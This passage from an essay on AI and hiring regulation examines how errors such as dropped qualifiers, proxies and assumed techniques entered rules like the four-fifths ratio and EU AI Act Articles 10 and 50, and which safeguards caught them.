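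New York City avoided part of the error in its rules on automated hiring tools, which it began enforcing in 2023. Employers must publish a similar ratio for each group, but the city divides the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group and sets no pass mark. Applicants and investigators can therefore use the ratio as information, but employers cannot present it as legal clearance.

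The guideline may be withdrawn. The EEOC removed its 2023 guidance from its website in January 2025, after the change of administration. National Law Review reports that the commission also plans to rescind interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Other agencies could continue to apply them. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the EEOC's chair expects to address legal questions about the guidelines in a future proposal, so the timetable may change.

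### Four kinds of error

These cases involve four different mistakes, and some involve more than one.

| Error | Examples | What would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody drops a qualifier | The CAPTCHA story; the 2021 text of Article 10 | Comparing the summary with the original |
| People treat a proxy as the thing itself | The four-fifths ratio as discrimination; training compute as danger | Looking for cases where the two differ |
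| The writer assumes that a technique exists | Readable AI models; error-free data | Asking for a working example |
| Programmers reduce a legal rule to code | Fairness toolkits | Asking a lawyer what else the rule requires |

Dropped qualifiers are the hardest misstatements to prevent, because every summary leaves something out. It helps to check whether the missing words would change what a reader should do. For example, a legislator who knew that the 2023 classroom exercise on pandemics had no comparison group would have had reason to give its result less weight.

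The four-fifths rule, like the compute thresholds, began as a way to select cases for closer examination. Both are misused when people treat a case that was not selected as proven safe or fair, because nobody then examines it closely.

Assuming that a technique exists is often easier to defend in a law than in testimony. Legislators may set a difficult requirement to make companies invent a way to meet it. When Congress set emission limits in 1970, for instance, American car makers had no proven way to meet them, and the limits helped bring about the catalytic converter. But a witness who describes a future technique as finished gives lawmakers a reason to remove other protections now. Article 10 could not be justified as a way to spur invention, because a requirement for no errors at all would have been out of reach even with much better tools.

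### Which safeguards worked

Publishing the draft of Article 10 worked best, because the error was public for three years before the Act passed and companies facing large fines had good reason to object. Evidence from many sources similarly protected the House of Lords committee. A mistake in a newspaper story or a software manual meets much less organised opposition, since nobody has to approve the text before it spreads.

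Involving technical experts in drafting protects against errors less than it seems to. The letter to Biden contained the false claim about black boxes even though some of its signatories understood neural networks very well. Carmack explained that he had not proofread it. Experts help when they control the wording, as they did in the groups that drafted the testing rules in the EU's Code of Practice, but their signatures alone are much weaker evidence that a text is accurate.

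Clauses such as "as far as technically feasible" prevent impossible duties, but they make a rule harder to enforce. Suppose a provider's watermark survives only 60% of ordinary edits, such as cropping and compression. Under an absolute duty, a regulator could prove a breach with one image whose watermark could not be detected. Under Article 50, it may have to show that a better method existed, suited that type of content and did not cost too much, and the provider knows more than the regulator about all three.

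Such a clause may also discourage research. If a company proves that a better method is feasible, regulators can then expect the company to use it. Article 50 limits this problem by referring to the *generally acknowledged* state of the art, so a company cannot excuse a poor watermark merely by declining to develop a better one. Regulators would still need public tests that compare watermarks under the same edits, because otherwise each provider can choose the edits that its own watermark survives.

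The absolute version would also have been hard to enforce. If every company breaks a rule, the regulator has to choose whom to punish, and companies will spend money on avoiding attention. A measurable tolerance, like the Chinese limit on unacceptable training data, avoids both problems. But someone has to choose and defend the number, and for Article 10 the EU left that to be settled in technical standards.

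Later guidelines can supply such details without a new law. The Commission did this when it allowed a 30% margin of error in estimates of training compute. But guidelines are easy to withdraw. The EEOC's correction of the four-fifths error stayed on its website for less than two years.

Powers to amend rules have done less than their supporters hoped. The Commission had apparently not used its power to change the EU's compute threshold by the time enforcement began, and the EU had to pass an amending law to postpone the high-risk duties. Fairness software has no equivalent procedure for amendments. If the EEOC rescinds its guidelines, the 80% threshold will remain in any toolkit whose maintainers do not remove it, and in every copy that companies have already built into their own systems.
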